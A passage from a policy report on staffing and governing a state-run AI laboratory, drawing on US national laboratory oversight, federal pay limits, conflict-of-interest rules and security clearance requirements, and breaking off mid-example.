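The commission criticized both the laboratories and the department. Laboratories hid problems, started new programs quietly and went to Congress without telling the department. The department responded with milestones, spending limits and detailed rules, including its own rules for low-risk matters such as human resources. Six different groups helped manage or oversee a laboratory, and almost anyone in the chain could refuse a request that only people at the top could approve. Livermore's site office made more than 1,000 walk-through inspections a year, in addition to its formal assessments.

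The budget was just as finely divided. In fiscal 2014 Congress split the weapons program's single appropriation into 70 activities. The department split these into 321 accounting codes, which became 1,278 separate pots of money when divided among the sites. Including money left from earlier years, officials were managing 2,369 pots. Moving a large sum between the main categories required congressional approval, which NNSA told the commission took three to six months each time.

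This may be the most damaging finding for an AI laboratory. A research director who wanted to move computing budget from a failing approach to a better one could wait longer for permission than the computing run would take. The state could avoid this problem by giving the laboratory a few large appropriations that last several years. Congress would then have to give up some control, which it has usually tightened after a scandal.

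Overhead was a more complicated matter. The commission compared indirect costs, such as administration and security, with the direct costs of research:

| Institutions | Indirect costs per $100 of direct costs |
|---|---|
| Weapons laboratories | $85 |
| Other Energy Department laboratories | $58 |
| Leading research universities | $57 |

The commission thought a fairer comparison would add about $10 to both laboratory figures. It still considered the ordinary laboratories comparable with universities, and it attributed the weapons laboratories' higher cost to nuclear and classified work. A state AI laboratory that guarded its model weights closely would presumably have some of the same costs. But they would matter less than at Livermore, because an AI laboratory spends most of its money on computing, which needs fewer administrators per dollar than research staff do.

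These reviews are imperfect evidence because they rely heavily on interviews, and several of their members had spent their careers running contractors or laboratories, so they were likely to favor more freedom for both. Some of the oversight was also justified. The Augustine–Mies panel faulted the contractors mostly for failing to put "top talent" into their management teams, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Advisory panel tells Congress nuclear weapons complex too big and too old* (2014). The same article reports that some department officials concluded that Sandia, the third weapons laboratory, which Lockheed Martin then ran, had used federal money to hire a former member of Congress to lobby for an extension of Lockheed's contract. She denied lobbying, but the department made the laboratory repay the money.

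The department and two of its advisory bodies largely agreed with the commission's diagnosis, according to Ambrose (2016), in *DOE Responds to Commission Finding Dysfunctional Relationship Between Department and National Labs*. Relations were much better at some laboratories than at others. The commission's co-chairs told Congress that the Office of Science's laboratories generally had a less "broken" relationship with the department, E&E News reported. These laboratories do mostly unclassified work and have had fewer scandals. Some site offices elsewhere had cut their staff by half after the laboratories built systems for checking their own compliance.

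A follow-up panel found improvement at the weapons laboratories too. The National Academies' *Governance and Management of the Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2020) described relations between NNSA and its contractors as less adversarial, although the panel called the progress fragile and saw it mostly among senior managers. Paperwork and uncertain funding still strained scientists and engineers. The manager of the program to make new plutonium cores for warheads had to refer some technical disputes to more senior officials.

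Both earlier reviews recommended that the Department of Energy replace award fees with fixed fees, but its 2025 guide still treats the award fee as the normal choice. By then, more than 50 studies had examined the laboratories over four decades, and many had made the same complaints. A government can evidently know for a long time what is wrong with how it runs a laboratory and still be unable to fix it.

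One comparison does favor contractors. The National Energy Technology Laboratory is the only one of the 17 laboratories staffed by federal employees, and the commission found that its research had been less consistent than that of the best laboratories. The commission thought that converting it to a contractor-run laboratory would help with recruitment. But the comparison rests on a single, unusual laboratory. Only about a tenth of its money paid for its own research, and its director spent much of his time on an office that managed contracts for others.

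### Successes and overruns

The weapons laboratories have done their central job. They designed every warhead in the American arsenal. Since the last US nuclear test, in 1992, they have kept the aging arsenal in service, using computer models and experiments to judge whether the weapons would still work. The other laboratories run particle accelerators, X-ray sources and supercomputers for thousands of outside researchers. The commission found that about three-quarters of the laboratories' journal articles over a decade had outside co-authors.

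The laboratories' record with large construction projects is much worse. In the 1990s, Livermore planned to build the National Ignition Facility, a stadium-sized laser for fusion experiments, by 2003 for about $1.2 billion. It opened in 2009 and cost about $3.5 billion. The experimenters then missed their 2012 target for ignition, the point at which the fuel releases more energy than the laser delivers to it. They achieved ignition in December 2022, when the laser delivered 2.05 megajoules and the fuel released 3.15.

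In 2012, after years of design work on the Uranium Processing Facility, a factory for weapons parts in Tennessee, the engineers realized that the equipment would not fit. Raising the roof by 13 feet would have added roughly half a billion dollars to the cost. NNSA had the plant redesigned, and the National Academies credited this and a similar redesign at Los Alamos with saving billions of dollars. In 2018 NNSA promised to finish the plant for $6.5 billion by 2025. It later raised its estimate to more than $10 billion and put off completion until the 2030s.

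GAO put the department's contract management on its list of high-risk government operations in 1990. It removed the Office of Science in 2009, after that office improved its control of projects, but the weapons and nuclear cleanup programs were still on the list in 2025. GAO has also criticized how officials grade contractors. Six offices used three different approaches between 2006 and 2016, and GAO's *Performance Evaluations Could Better Assess Management and Operating Contractor Costs* (2019) found their evaluations weak on whether the operator had controlled its costs. So an operator could earn a good grade, and perhaps a longer contract, without officials properly examining its costs.

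Whether a state AI laboratory would have similar overruns depends on what the state would have to build. Nuclear factories are one-off structures with extreme safety requirements, whereas data centers are fairly standard and several companies know how to build them quickly. The Office of Science's better record suggests that the contract itself does not cause the overruns. A state AI laboratory could avoid most of them by buying or leasing its computing from experienced suppliers. A site specially hardened to stop foreign spies from stealing the model weights would be closer to the projects that NNSA has managed badly.

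### The Jet Propulsion Laboratory and the Psyche delay

The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), near Los Angeles, works under a different agency and a simpler contract. NASA owns the facility and Caltech, a private university, runs it as an FFRDC. NASA sets the goals. JPL can propose its own missions or compete for NASA's, and NASA assigns it others directly. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* recounts that NASA directly assigned JPL the Mars rover Perseverance, as part of its case for an AI laboratory that would also be an FFRDC.

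JPL has an outstanding record. It built the two Voyager spacecraft, which launched in 1977 and have left the region dominated by the sun, and it has landed a series of rovers on Mars. Around 2009 NASA replaced its incentive fee with a fixed one. JPL's staff told the commission that this had reduced bureaucracy, and that the real incentive was the prospect of more work from NASA. (JPL's director, Charles Elachi, was one of the commissioners.)

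Psyche, a mission to a metal-rich asteroid, was supposed to launch in the summer of 2022. The spacecraft was nearly ready, but the team had not finished testing its guidance software, and NASA called off the launch in June. NASA appointed an independent board led by Thomas Young, a retired aerospace executive, and the board reported that November.

The board traced much of the delay to problems across JPL. The laboratory had taken on more projects than its experienced staff could handle. It was especially short of engineers for flight software and guidance and navigation, and it was losing staff to commercial space companies, which wanted the same skills and often paid more. As a result, Psyche had too few senior engineers, and some key posts stayed empty for long periods. Remote work during the pandemic made matters worse, because managers no longer heard about problems by talking to people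 in corridors and at their desks. Some members of the team had raised concerns, but senior managers did not grasp how serious they were.

NASA and JPL acted quickly on the report. JPL moved experienced people onto Psyche and changed its senior management, and NASA postponed a Venus mission by at least three years, partly to free engineers for other projects. Psyche launched in October 2023. The 14-month delay raised the mission's cost from about $1 billion to about $1.2 billion and pushed its arrival at the asteroid from 2026 to 2029. In 2023 the board praised JPL's response.

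JPL's employees work for Caltech, so the General Schedule never applied to them. The laboratory had interesting projects, a famous name and decades of experience, but it still lost engineers once private companies began doing similar work. A few vacancies in software and navigation were enough to delay a spacecraft that hundreds of people had worked on.

Federal budgets then undid part of the repair. JPL had hired staff for a mission to bring rock samples back from Mars, but in 2024 Congress and NASA could not agree on how much to spend on it. Unsure what work NASA would give it, JPL laid off about 530 employees that February, another 325 in November and about 550 in October 2025, even though it had recently been short of experienced engineers.

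### Strengths that depend on having no rival

The University of California could keep weapons designers with modest salaries, a good pension and a lifetime of unusual work because the government kept its monopoly on warhead design after the war. JPL also faced little competition for staff until commercial space companies became serious employers. AI researchers already have several private companies to choose from.

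The operator's fee would not make up for this. By the commission's figures, the fee available to the department's laboratory operators averaged 1.76 percent of the laboratory's budget. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about $24 billion a year, annualized, on staff and computing. At that percentage, the operator of a laboratory that size would earn roughly $420 million a year. That would be a good return for a university, but it is less than half a percent of the paper value of the stock options that Anthropic's employees held.

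The laboratories can also be slow partly because they have no rival. Livermore reached ignition ten years after its target, and the result was still a scientific first. If an AI laboratory finished a model ten months late, people outside might already be using a better one. The state might still want the late model for secret work, or because it trusted its own laboratory more than a company, but it would no longer be running a frontier laboratory.

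Other strengths don't require a monopoly and should carry over to nationalized AI laboratories. The government can change a laboratory's operator without dispersing the staff, employ scientists outside the civil service, cover a contractor's bills every night, and set two laboratories to compete on the same problem. All of this would be useful to a state that took over an AI company with its researchers in place.

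Nationalizing every frontier laboratory would leave researchers no domestic private rival to join, which would bring conditions closer to those at Los Alamos and Livermore. But researchers could still move abroad or into other well-paid technical work, and foreign laboratories would keep improving their models. Without private companies for comparison, the government might not notice for some time that its own laboratories were falling behind. On this evidence, taking over one laboratory and leaving its competitors private would be the hardest course, because the state would have to run it under the department's usual controls while other companies tried to hire its best people.

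## Federal pay rules and the price of AI researchers

A state laboratory with private rivals would have to compete for researchers, and federal law limits what it could offer government employees. The General Schedule, the main federal pay scale, has 15 grades of ten steps each. Experienced scientists and engineers are usually in the top three grades. The base scale for 2026 starts at $22,584, according to the Office of Personnel Management (OPM)'s *Salary Table 2026-GS* (2026), and ends at about $164,000. OPM's *January 2026 Pay Adjustments* records a 1.0 percent raise that year. Agencies add a supplement for local labor costs, about 34 percent in Washington and 46 percent around San Francisco.

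Salary and supplement together may not exceed Level IV of the Executive Schedule, the separate pay scale for senior appointees. OPM's *Salary Table No. 2026-EX* (2026) puts Level IV at $197,200 and Level I, the rate for cabinet secretaries, at $253,100. In San Francisco, an employee in the top grade reaches the ceiling at about the third step, so the remaining steps do not raise pay.

Salary, bonuses and allowances together also may not normally exceed Level I of the Executive Schedule in a calendar year. For senior staff at agencies with approved appraisal systems, the limit is the vice president's official salary, about $292,000. The agency must defer any bonus above the limit to a later year, so it cannot make up for a low salary with a big signing bonus.

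### The exceptions

Congress has made many exceptions for scientists and engineers. The simplest is a separate pay scale for senior scientific and professional posts. OPM's *Salary Table No. 2026-SL/ST* (2026) lists a range of $151,661 to $228,000, with a lower maximum of $209,600 at agencies without an approved appraisal system.

Critical position pay allows higher salaries. Congress created it in 1990 for posts that need an extremely high level of expertise, and an agency may use it only to the extent needed to recruit or keep an exceptionally well-qualified person. The law allows up to 800 such posts across the government, but in 2025 OPM had authorized only 65, in 15 agencies, and only 25 people were receiving critical pay, according to OPM's *Critical Position Pay Authority* (2026).

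The Trump administration loosened the rules in 2026. In May the president approved up to 400 critical posts at salaries of up to $400,000, the first time a president had approved critical pay above Level I. OPM's director, Kupor (2026), explained in *Critical Pay, Critical Talent, and Critical Minerals* that these posts were for investment, engineering, financial and legal specialists who would work on deals in industries such as critical minerals. In August OPM made Level I the normal maximum for critical pay and allowed its director to approve higher rates without further presidential approval. Kupor (2026) listed "advanced research leaders" among the people who might qualify in *Final Regulations for Critical Position Pay Authority*.

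A state AI laboratory could therefore ask for $400,000 salaries under current law, but it would soon run out of posts. If agencies fill the 400 investment posts and keep the 65 older ones, 335 remain for the rest of the government, fewer than Anthropic's net hires in two months. An agency can also reduce or withdraw critical pay, and an employee who had notice of this has no right of appeal.

Some departments have their own pay systems. The Department of Homeland Security launched one for cybersecurity specialists in November 2021, seven years after Congress authorized it, with 150 posts to fill in the first year. It normally allowed salaries up to the vice president's, then $255,800, and up to $332,100 in limited cases. The health department has a much larger exception, Title 42, which it uses mainly for biomedical researchers. GAO counted about 6,700 people on it in 2010, roughly a fifth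 of whom earned more than the General Schedule ceiling. Title 42 is probably the best American precedent for a large civil-service research staff with its own pay rules.

The Pentagon's exceptions are narrower. DARPA, its agency for speculative research, may appoint about 140 scientists and engineers for terms of up to four years, extendable by two. Most can earn up to the pay of a senior scientific post, and five can earn up to 150 percent of Level I, or about $380,000. The Defense Department may also employ up to 2,500 "highly qualified experts" for about five years at a time. DARPA's system works well for an agency whose staff choose and fund research that others carry out, but it would be too small for a laboratory that trains its own models.

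Agencies can also borrow professors. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, a university lends a researcher for two years, with a possible two more, and keeps paying the salary while the agency reimburses some or all of it. The General Schedule ceiling does not apply. The National Science Foundation relies heavily on this arrangement, and its inspector general found that 184 borrowed staff in 2012 cost about $6.7 million a year more than federal employees would have. The act covers universities, state and local governments, federally funded research and development centers and some nonprofits, but not companies, where most frontier AI researchers work.

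### The US Tech Force

OPM launched the US Tech Force in December 2025 to bring about 1,000 technologists, most of them early in their careers, into government for a year or two. It advertised salaries of roughly $150,000 to $200,000. Agencies hire the recruits directly, as Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025) reported. In the earlier and much smaller US Digital Corps, one agency hired the fellows and lent them to other agencies, according to LawAI's *US Tech Force*.

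Tech Force recruits its managers in a new way. About 30 companies agreed to provide managers, who take leave from their employers but do not have to cut ties with them, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump's Tech Force hiring effort extends application deadline* (2026). The companies include OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, and OPM expected them to provide more than 100 managers.

By June 2026 the Tech Force had hired roughly 200 people, but only one technologist from a partner company had started work. In November it had about 500 engineers, half its original goal, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). That is about 45 hires a month, compared with about 200 at Anthropic. The Tech Force was recruiting for 20-odd agencies that had lost more than 20,000 technologists in 2025. Its recruits mostly modernize government systems, work that is easier to hire for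 than frontier research.

### Shares and the conflict-of-interest laws

Technology companies pay much of their staff's compensation in restricted stock units, which are promises of shares that vest, or become the employee's property, over several years. An employee who resigns normally forfeits any unvested shares. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) called this "an existential challenge" for recruiting from industry.

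Two criminal statutes apply to federal employees who keep a stake in a company. One, section 209 of the criminal code, forbids anyone but the government to pay them for their government work. In March 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised that Tech Force members on unpaid leave from their companies could keep receiving shares awarded earlier. *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026) reasons that an outside payment breaks the law only if it has an intentional, direct link to government service. It treats shares as a reward for past work if the company awarded them before government service was being considered and they would vest in the same way during other kinds of leave. The office was less sure about discretionary awards made around the time a company nominated someone, and advised companies to make any such awards before choosing their nominees.

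The advice applies poorly to frontier AI companies. The lawyers assumed a large, publicly traded employer with many lines of business, and a recruit at grade 14 with no part in making policy. They did not consider start-ups, whose shares may be partly a substitute for salary. OpenAI and Anthropic were both private at the time, and each essentially sells one thing.

They also assumed that each recruit would stay out of any matter affecting his or her company, because section 208 bars federal employees from taking part in official matters in which they have a financial interest. Richard Painter, a White House ethics lawyer under George W. Bush, doubted that this would work for someone advising on AI while holding AI stock. Such an arrangement "would have been a no-go" in his day, he said in Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026).

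A Tech Force manager who is rebuilding a benefits website can leave Microsoft's contract to a colleague. A senior researcher at a state AI laboratory who held OpenAI shares would find it much harder to avoid matters affecting OpenAI. Some pure research might not count as such a matter, but buying chips, testing a rival's model or negotiating a joint project easily could, and the laboratory would then be paying for expertise that the researcher could not use.

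Federal employees usually resolve a financial conflict of interest by selling the asset. Section 1043 of the tax code lets those who have to sell postpone the capital gains tax. They must first obtain a certificate from the Office of Government Ethics, then put the proceeds into Treasury securities or diversified funds within 60 days of the sale. The tax is due when they sell those investments. On a gain of $5 million, at the top federal rate of 23.8 percent, this postpones a bill of $1.19 million. Henry Paulson used the rule in 2006, when he became Treasury secretary and sold about $500 million of Goldman Sachs stock.

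Section 1043 is less useful for unvested shares, because an employee cannot sell them, and it does not postpone the income tax due when shares vest. Shares in a private company can be hard to sell even after they vest, so a stock market listing would make it easier for Anthropic's staff to enter government. Under the company's filing, eligible holders could sell or transfer up to 10 percent of their holdings on the first day of trading and another 35 percent after the 2026 annual results, according to IBTimes UK.

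### Pay at contractor-operated laboratories

Sections 208 and 209, like the General Schedule, do not cover a contractor's employees, although government contracts have separate conflict-of-interest rules. The main legal limit on these employees' pay is a cap on what a contractor can charge the government for any one of them, which was $671,000 for 2025. The cap covers salary, bonuses, deferred pay and some retirement contributions. A contractor can pay more from its own funds, and an agency head can exempt scientists and engineers whose skills the government needs.

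A contractor-operated AI laboratory could therefore pay more than three times the General Schedule ceiling, or more with an exemption. Existing Energy Department laboratories pay far less. They tend to advertise AI research jobs at between $150,000 and $250,000, and they have no shares to offer.

### What AI companies pay

AI companies often pay new PhDs twice the salary ceiling for most federal workers, and senior researchers five times the ceiling or more, according to the Federation of American Scientists. At the 2026 ceiling, those multiples equal about $394,000 and $986,000. The federation was arguing for a new government laboratory outside the civil service, so it had some reason to stress the gap, but other evidence also suggests a large one. Visa filings that Business Insider compiled in 2025 showed base salaries of $200,000 to $530,000 for technical staff at OpenAI and $300,000 to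 $690,000 at Anthropic.

Shares are usually worth more than the salary. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock compensation averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic had $23.7 billion of expense still to record for restricted stock units, over an average of about 2.1 years. Dividing that by its 5,300 employees gives about $4.5 million each. Many employees will have much less, because early and senior staff usually hold larger awards. But the figure may understate the shares' current value. They sold for $25.91 in an April sale open to selected shareholders, including staff, while Mint reports an assumed price of $74 in the public offering.

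A few researchers get far more. In June 2025 OpenAI's Sam Altman said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. The New York Times later reported that Meta had hired Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, for about $250 million over four years. Packages like these probably went to a few dozen people at most, and a state laboratory would not need to match them to fill most of its posts. But it might need a few such people to decide what research to do, and they are the hardest for a government to pay.

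The budget could cover ordinary market rates. Paying 1,000 researchers $2 million each would cost $2 billion a year, about a ninth of what Anthropic was spending on computing in the first half of 2026. The political problem would be harder, because each researcher would earn nearly eight times as much as a cabinet secretary.

### One researcher under different employers

Suppose a senior researcher at an AI company earns a salary of $400,000 and holds 100,000 unvested shares, a quarter of which vest each year. The shares are worth $2.6 million in total at Anthropic's April price and $7.4 million at $74 a share. The table excludes taxes, benefits and new awards, and assumes the researcher resigns unless otherwise noted.

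| Employer | Yearly salary | Shares vesting in the first year | Remaining unvested shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private company (stays put) | $400,000 | $0.65–1.85 million | Keeps them |
| Civil service, General Schedule | Up to $197,200 | None | Loses them |
| Civil service, critical pay | $253,100 normally, $400,000 at the highest rate approved for a group of posts | None | Loses them |
| Civil service, on leave from the company | Up to $197,200 | $0.65–1.85 million | Keeps them if the company agrees and the researcher returns |
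| Contractor-operated laboratory | About $250,000, with up to $671,000 chargeable | None | Loses them |
| Company taken over by the state | $400,000 | $0.65–1.85 million if the state honors the awards | Depends on the terms |
| Consortium, on the company's payroll | $400,000 | $0.65–1.85 million | Keeps them |

If the researcher stays put, they make $1.05 million a year at the lower share price and $2.25 million at the higher one. The highest civil-service salary in the table is less than half of either amount. A contractor-operated laboratory that paid the full $671,000 would come closer, but it would need an exemption or its own money to make up for the lost shares.

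Taking leave from the company looks almost as good for a researcher as staying, but leave lasts only a year or two and would create the conflicts of interest that worried Painter. A consortium would have a similar problem, because its researchers would keep shares in their own companies and might hold back ideas that would help a rival.

A takeover would give the state the most freedom to set its own terms, but at a high price. Anthropic's unvested options were worth about $48 billion in June. Adding the $23.7 billion for restricted stock units brings the cost of honoring the awards in cash to about $72 billion, roughly twice the cost of the Manhattan Project in today's money. The state could make the payments on the original vesting dates, which would give people a reason to stay. If it cancelled the awards, the researcher in the example would immediately lose more than 60 percent of the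 year's pay and could probably get it back by joining a competitor.

### Can mission, computing and publishing replace money?

Some recruiters think the government worries too much about pay. In MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Faster Hiring and Stronger Support for Government Tech Talent*, Jennifer Anastasoff, who runs the nonprofit Tech Talent Project, says that roughly 11,000 technologists have expressed interest in public service through her organization. She says agencies lose such people by hiring too slowly. NobleReach, a foundation that places young technologists in public service, had 250 applicants for 20 places in its first year and 3,000 applicants by its third. Adam Starr, OPM's chief information officer, said in MeriTalk's *OPM’s Adam Starr on Clearing the Path for Federal Tech Talent* that engineers most feared getting stuck in bureaucracy. In Britain, the AI Security Institute has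 hired people from leading AI companies on salaries of up to about £145,000.

These figures show that plenty of capable people would work for the government, but they are weaker evidence about frontier researchers. Expressing interest requires no commitment, and all three speakers were promoting their own programs. The candidates were also mostly young people or general technologists, who would give up less money than the researcher in the table.

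Higher up the pay scale, several researchers reportedly turned down enormous offers from Meta in 2025. Altman said in June that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted one, but within weeks several well-known researchers had left OpenAI for Meta. Money evidently persuaded some researchers and not others, and those who refused already had good pay, shares and plenty of computing. Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, so they presumably care about more than personal wealth, but they still have a reason to earn money they plan to give away.

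The Federation of American Scientists makes the strongest argument for publishing. It says that many leading industry researchers have looked for university posts at drastically lower salaries because they want more freedom in their research. It gives no numbers, and professors can often consult for companies and keep shares in them, which federal employees usually cannot do. The federation's proposed laboratory would let its scientists publish, but it would mostly study models that others had trained, and its budget would start at a few tens of millions of dollars a year.

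A state frontier laboratory could offer much more computing power, but it would have to keep its best methods secret and might have to classify them. A researcher tired of company secrecy would therefore gain little by moving there. The laboratory could be more open about safety research, which reveals less to rivals, and that might be enough to attract people who work mainly on safety.

Access to computing would attract academics more than company researchers. A university scientist with a few dozen chips would have far more computing power on a state cluster, and might well get a raise too. Someone at OpenAI already has access to one of the largest clusters in the world, and would move for computing only if the state gave their own project more of it.

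The likeliest recruits from the companies may be people who are already wealthy. After Anthropic lists its shares, some of its staff will be able to work for any salary, and section 1043 would let them sell their shares and defer the tax. A government's ability to recruit them depends partly on how quickly it hires. Anastasoff judges an agency by whether it could hire an interested candidate within two months. A laboratory that required security clearances would usually fail this test.

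## Citizenship and security clearance rules

In mid-2026, contractors' employees waited an average of 243 days for a Top Secret clearance, about four times the two months that Anastasoff allows an agency for hiring. Only US citizens can get a clearance, although an agency can sometimes grant narrower access to a researcher who is not a citizen.

Many AI researchers in the United States were born abroad, but the clearance rules depend mainly on citizenship rather than birthplace. A researcher from Shanghai who has become an American citizen can hold the highest clearance, but one with only a green card (permanent residence) cannot, however long they have lived in the country.

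### Who can hold a clearance

The two main levels of US security clearance are Secret and Top Secret, which are based on how much damage a disclosure could do. An agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor each applicant for a job that requires access. The applicant then fills in a long form on past homes, jobs, relatives, foreign travel and debts. Investigators check the answers, and officials called adjudicators decide whether to grant the clearance. Executive Order 12968, which President Clinton signed in 1995, reserves clearances for US citizens.

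The exception is a Limited Access Authorization, which lets a non-citizen see specific classified information. It goes no higher than Secret and ends with the one program or project it covers, according to *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities* from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which carries out most federal background investigations. ClearanceJobs' *Security Clearances for Non-U.S. Citizens* says the employer must explain in writing why it cannot use a citizen and what unusual expertise the non-citizen has. A Defense Department checklist reproduced by ATO Pathways limits these authorizations to rare cases of urgent need and allows no access while the request is pending.

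The 1995 order adds two more conditions. Investigators must be able to check the last ten years of the person's life, and the person may see only information at a level that the United States would release to their country. A British or Canadian researcher might qualify, but a Chinese citizen almost certainly would not. The procedure could bring one indispensable foreigner into a project, but it would be a poor way to staff a laboratory and useless for Top Secret work.

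The Energy Department runs its own clearance system, which most of its contractors' cleared employees use. Its Q clearance is equivalent to Top Secret and its L clearance to Secret (ClearanceJobs, 2018). The department decides who gets a clearance, but another agency conducts the investigations. A state AI laboratory under the Energy Department would presumably use Q and L clearances even if it did no nuclear work.

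### Foreign relatives and second passports

Adjudicators across the government apply thirteen guidelines, last revised in 2017. Two of them matter especially for people born abroad.

The guideline on foreign influence covers relatives, friends, property and business interests in other countries. The adjudicator considers whether a foreign government could use these ties to pressure the applicant, or whether they might divide the applicant's loyalties. The country matters a great deal, so parents in Beijing weigh much more heavily against an applicant than parents in Toronto. An applicant can address the concern by showing that the ties are slight, or that their life in the United States is so settled that they would put U.S. interests first in any conflict. But the adjudicator has to resolve doubts in the government's favor, and appeal judges at the Defense Department have put a very heavy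 burden on applicants with close family in hostile countries.

The guideline on foreign preference concerns applicants' own actions. Working for a foreign government, hiding a foreign passport or entering the United States on one can count against an applicant. Dual citizenship alone does not disqualify anyone. Before the 2017 revision, dual citizens often had to give up a foreign passport to be cleared.

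Naturalized citizens face the same clearance tests as citizens by birth. Those from China or India are usually not dual citizens, because both countries withdraw citizenship from people who acquire another. Family ties abroad are more likely to cause them difficulty, and can do the same for an American-born researcher with a spouse from China.

### Limits on unclassified work

A laboratory could leave much of its research unclassified. Non-citizens could then do that research without a clearance, but they would still face three other restrictions.

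A 1976 executive order generally bars non-citizens from the competitive civil service, with exceptions when an agency cannot find a qualified citizen. Contractors' employees are not in the civil service, so a contractor-operated laboratory could hire foreign researchers much more freely.

Export law applies to both kinds of laboratory. Under the Commerce Department's rules, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. This is called a deemed export, and it may need a license. Permanent residents are exempt. So is fundamental research that scientists intend to publish, which is why universities seldom need licenses. A laboratory that kept its training methods secret could not rely on the research exemption. How many licenses it needed would depend on which AI technology the government controlled. In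 January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule controlling exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models, but in May it announced it would rescind the rule.

The strictest limit applies at the nuclear weapons laboratories. Since April 15, 2025, the Energy Department has had to keep citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea out of the laboratories' non-public areas. The ban covers Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, as Ambrose (2024) reported when Congress was about to pass it. The Biden White House had objected that the department already screened visitors, according to ExchangeMonitor's *White House says proposed NDAA restriction on nuclear site visitors goes too far* (2024).

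The current text is in the U.S. Code's *Restrictions on access to national security laboratories by foreign visitors from sensitive countries*. It exempts permanent residents, and it does not cover parts of a site that do no work for NNSA, the agency in charge of nuclear weapons. The energy secretary can waive the bar for an individual, but must certify four things to Congress at least 30 days beforehand:

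- admitting the person serves national security;
- the visit will reveal no classified information;
- the department has consulted other agencies about the risks;
- a background review has found no unreported links to the four countries' military or intelligence services.

Under the second condition, a waiver could let a Chinese citizen into the building but not let them work on a classified AI model. This law would not cover a state AI laboratory on its own site, but Congress could easily extend it. The proposed *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2025* would bar the same nationalities, plus Cubans, from all the national laboratories. It has a similar exemption for permanent residents, according to CongressDocket's summary.

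Taken together, the rules treat people roughly as follows.

| Status | Security clearance | Non-public areas of the weapons laboratories | Export license for controlled technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizen by birth | Eligible | Not barred | Not needed |
| Naturalized or dual citizen | Eligible, with foreign ties weighed | Not barred | Not needed |
| Permanent resident | Ineligible, limited access possible | Not barred | Not needed |
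| Visa holder from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea | Ineligible, limited access very unlikely | Barred without a waiver | Often needed |
| Visa holder from another country | Ineligible, limited access possible | Not barred, though some nationalities need a background review | Depends on the technology and country |

### Processing times and backlog

The 243-day average for a Top Secret clearance comes from ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers that reports DCSA's figures. Starting the case took 20 days, the investigation 97 and the decision 126. A Secret clearance took 197 days, so classifying the work at that level would save only about six weeks. These averages cover all cases for Defense Department contractors, while older ones left out the slowest tenth. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) reports a Top Secret average of 227 days for the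 last quarter of 2025, calculated the older way, so the difference between 227 and 243 days does not show that the process has slowed down.

Average waits are shorter government-wide. Vetting for high-risk positions, which include those needing Top Secret clearances, took an average of 148 days from start to finish in early 2026, down from 220 in the summer of 2025, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). The council, which oversees federal vetting, has a target of 75 days. This average again leaves out the slowest tenth. ClearanceJobs' *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process* (2026) notes that it also includes many military recruits. The contractor figure is therefore the better guide for a contractor-operated laboratory.

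DCSA cut its pending investigations from about 259,000 in the summer of 2024 to 101,000 in early 2026, but the number then rose. The council's main report gives 121,000 for the spring quarter, while its *Supplemental Metrics* for the same quarter give more than 152,000. The supplement attributes the rise partly to a surge in requests from the military and other agencies, and partly to alerts from continuous vetting, the automated checks that have replaced periodic reinvestigations of cleared staff. Finishing so many investigations had also shifted part of the backlog to adjudicators, who had 12,000 backlogged cases in March, according to the minutes of NISPPAC (2026), a committee of officials and contractors.

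The government's own data on vetting times is unreliable. A 2025 GAO audit found 86 percent of agencies' data inaccurate, and a third of it was off by more than 20 percent, according to *What DCSA Actually Does*. The Defense Department has been developing a new computer system for vetting since 2016, and in 2026 GAO was still urging the department to finish deploying it.

The council estimates that about 80 percent of new staff start work before the process ends, on the basis of a preliminary decision. That decision took 24 days on average for high-risk positions in spring 2026, although only some agencies report this figure. New staff still need an interim or final clearance before they can see classified material. The process is much faster for people who already hold a clearance, and transfers to a new organization within the Defense Department took about two days.

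Accrediting a building can take longer than clearing the people who work in it. Contractors told NISPPAC that accrediting secure facilities was taking 12 to 18 months because of a backlog at a single accrediting organization. A government that took over an AI company would have to get the company's offices accredited or move the staff to accredited facilities.

### Where AI researchers come from

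OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not appear to publish their researchers' citizenship. The best-known survey, by the think tank MacroPolo, covered researchers who had papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Among those working at US institutions, about 38 percent had taken their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States, up from 27 and 31 percent in 2019.

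The country where a researcher took their first degree is a rough guide to birthplace and a worse one to citizenship, because some researchers with Chinese degrees will have since become Americans and some with American degrees were foreign students. The survey is also several years old and covers only people who publish, which researchers at frontier companies do less and less.

Newer evidence comes from much smaller groups. All 11 researchers Meta named when it announced its superintelligence laboratory in June 2025 were immigrants, and seven had been born in China, according to the New York Times. Meta had picked them for their reputations, so they are a poor guide to the average engineer, but they may be a better guide to the few people who choose a laboratory's research, whom a state would find hardest to replace. A 2025 Carnegie Endowment study followed 100 leading Chinese researchers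 who had been at US institutions in 2019 and found 87 still there. Many of them have presumably had time to get green cards, and some to become citizens.

Younger foreign-born researchers are less likely to have had time to become citizens. In the early 2020s, people on temporary visas earned about three in five US doctorates in computer science. A laboratory that hired mainly new graduates would therefore have a higher share of non-citizens than one that hired experienced staff.

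### An example with 1,000 staff

Suppose a state takes over a laboratory with 1,000 technical staff and decides that all of them need Top Secret clearances. The number it can clear is:

cleared = staff × share who are citizens × share of citizens who apply × share of applicants approved

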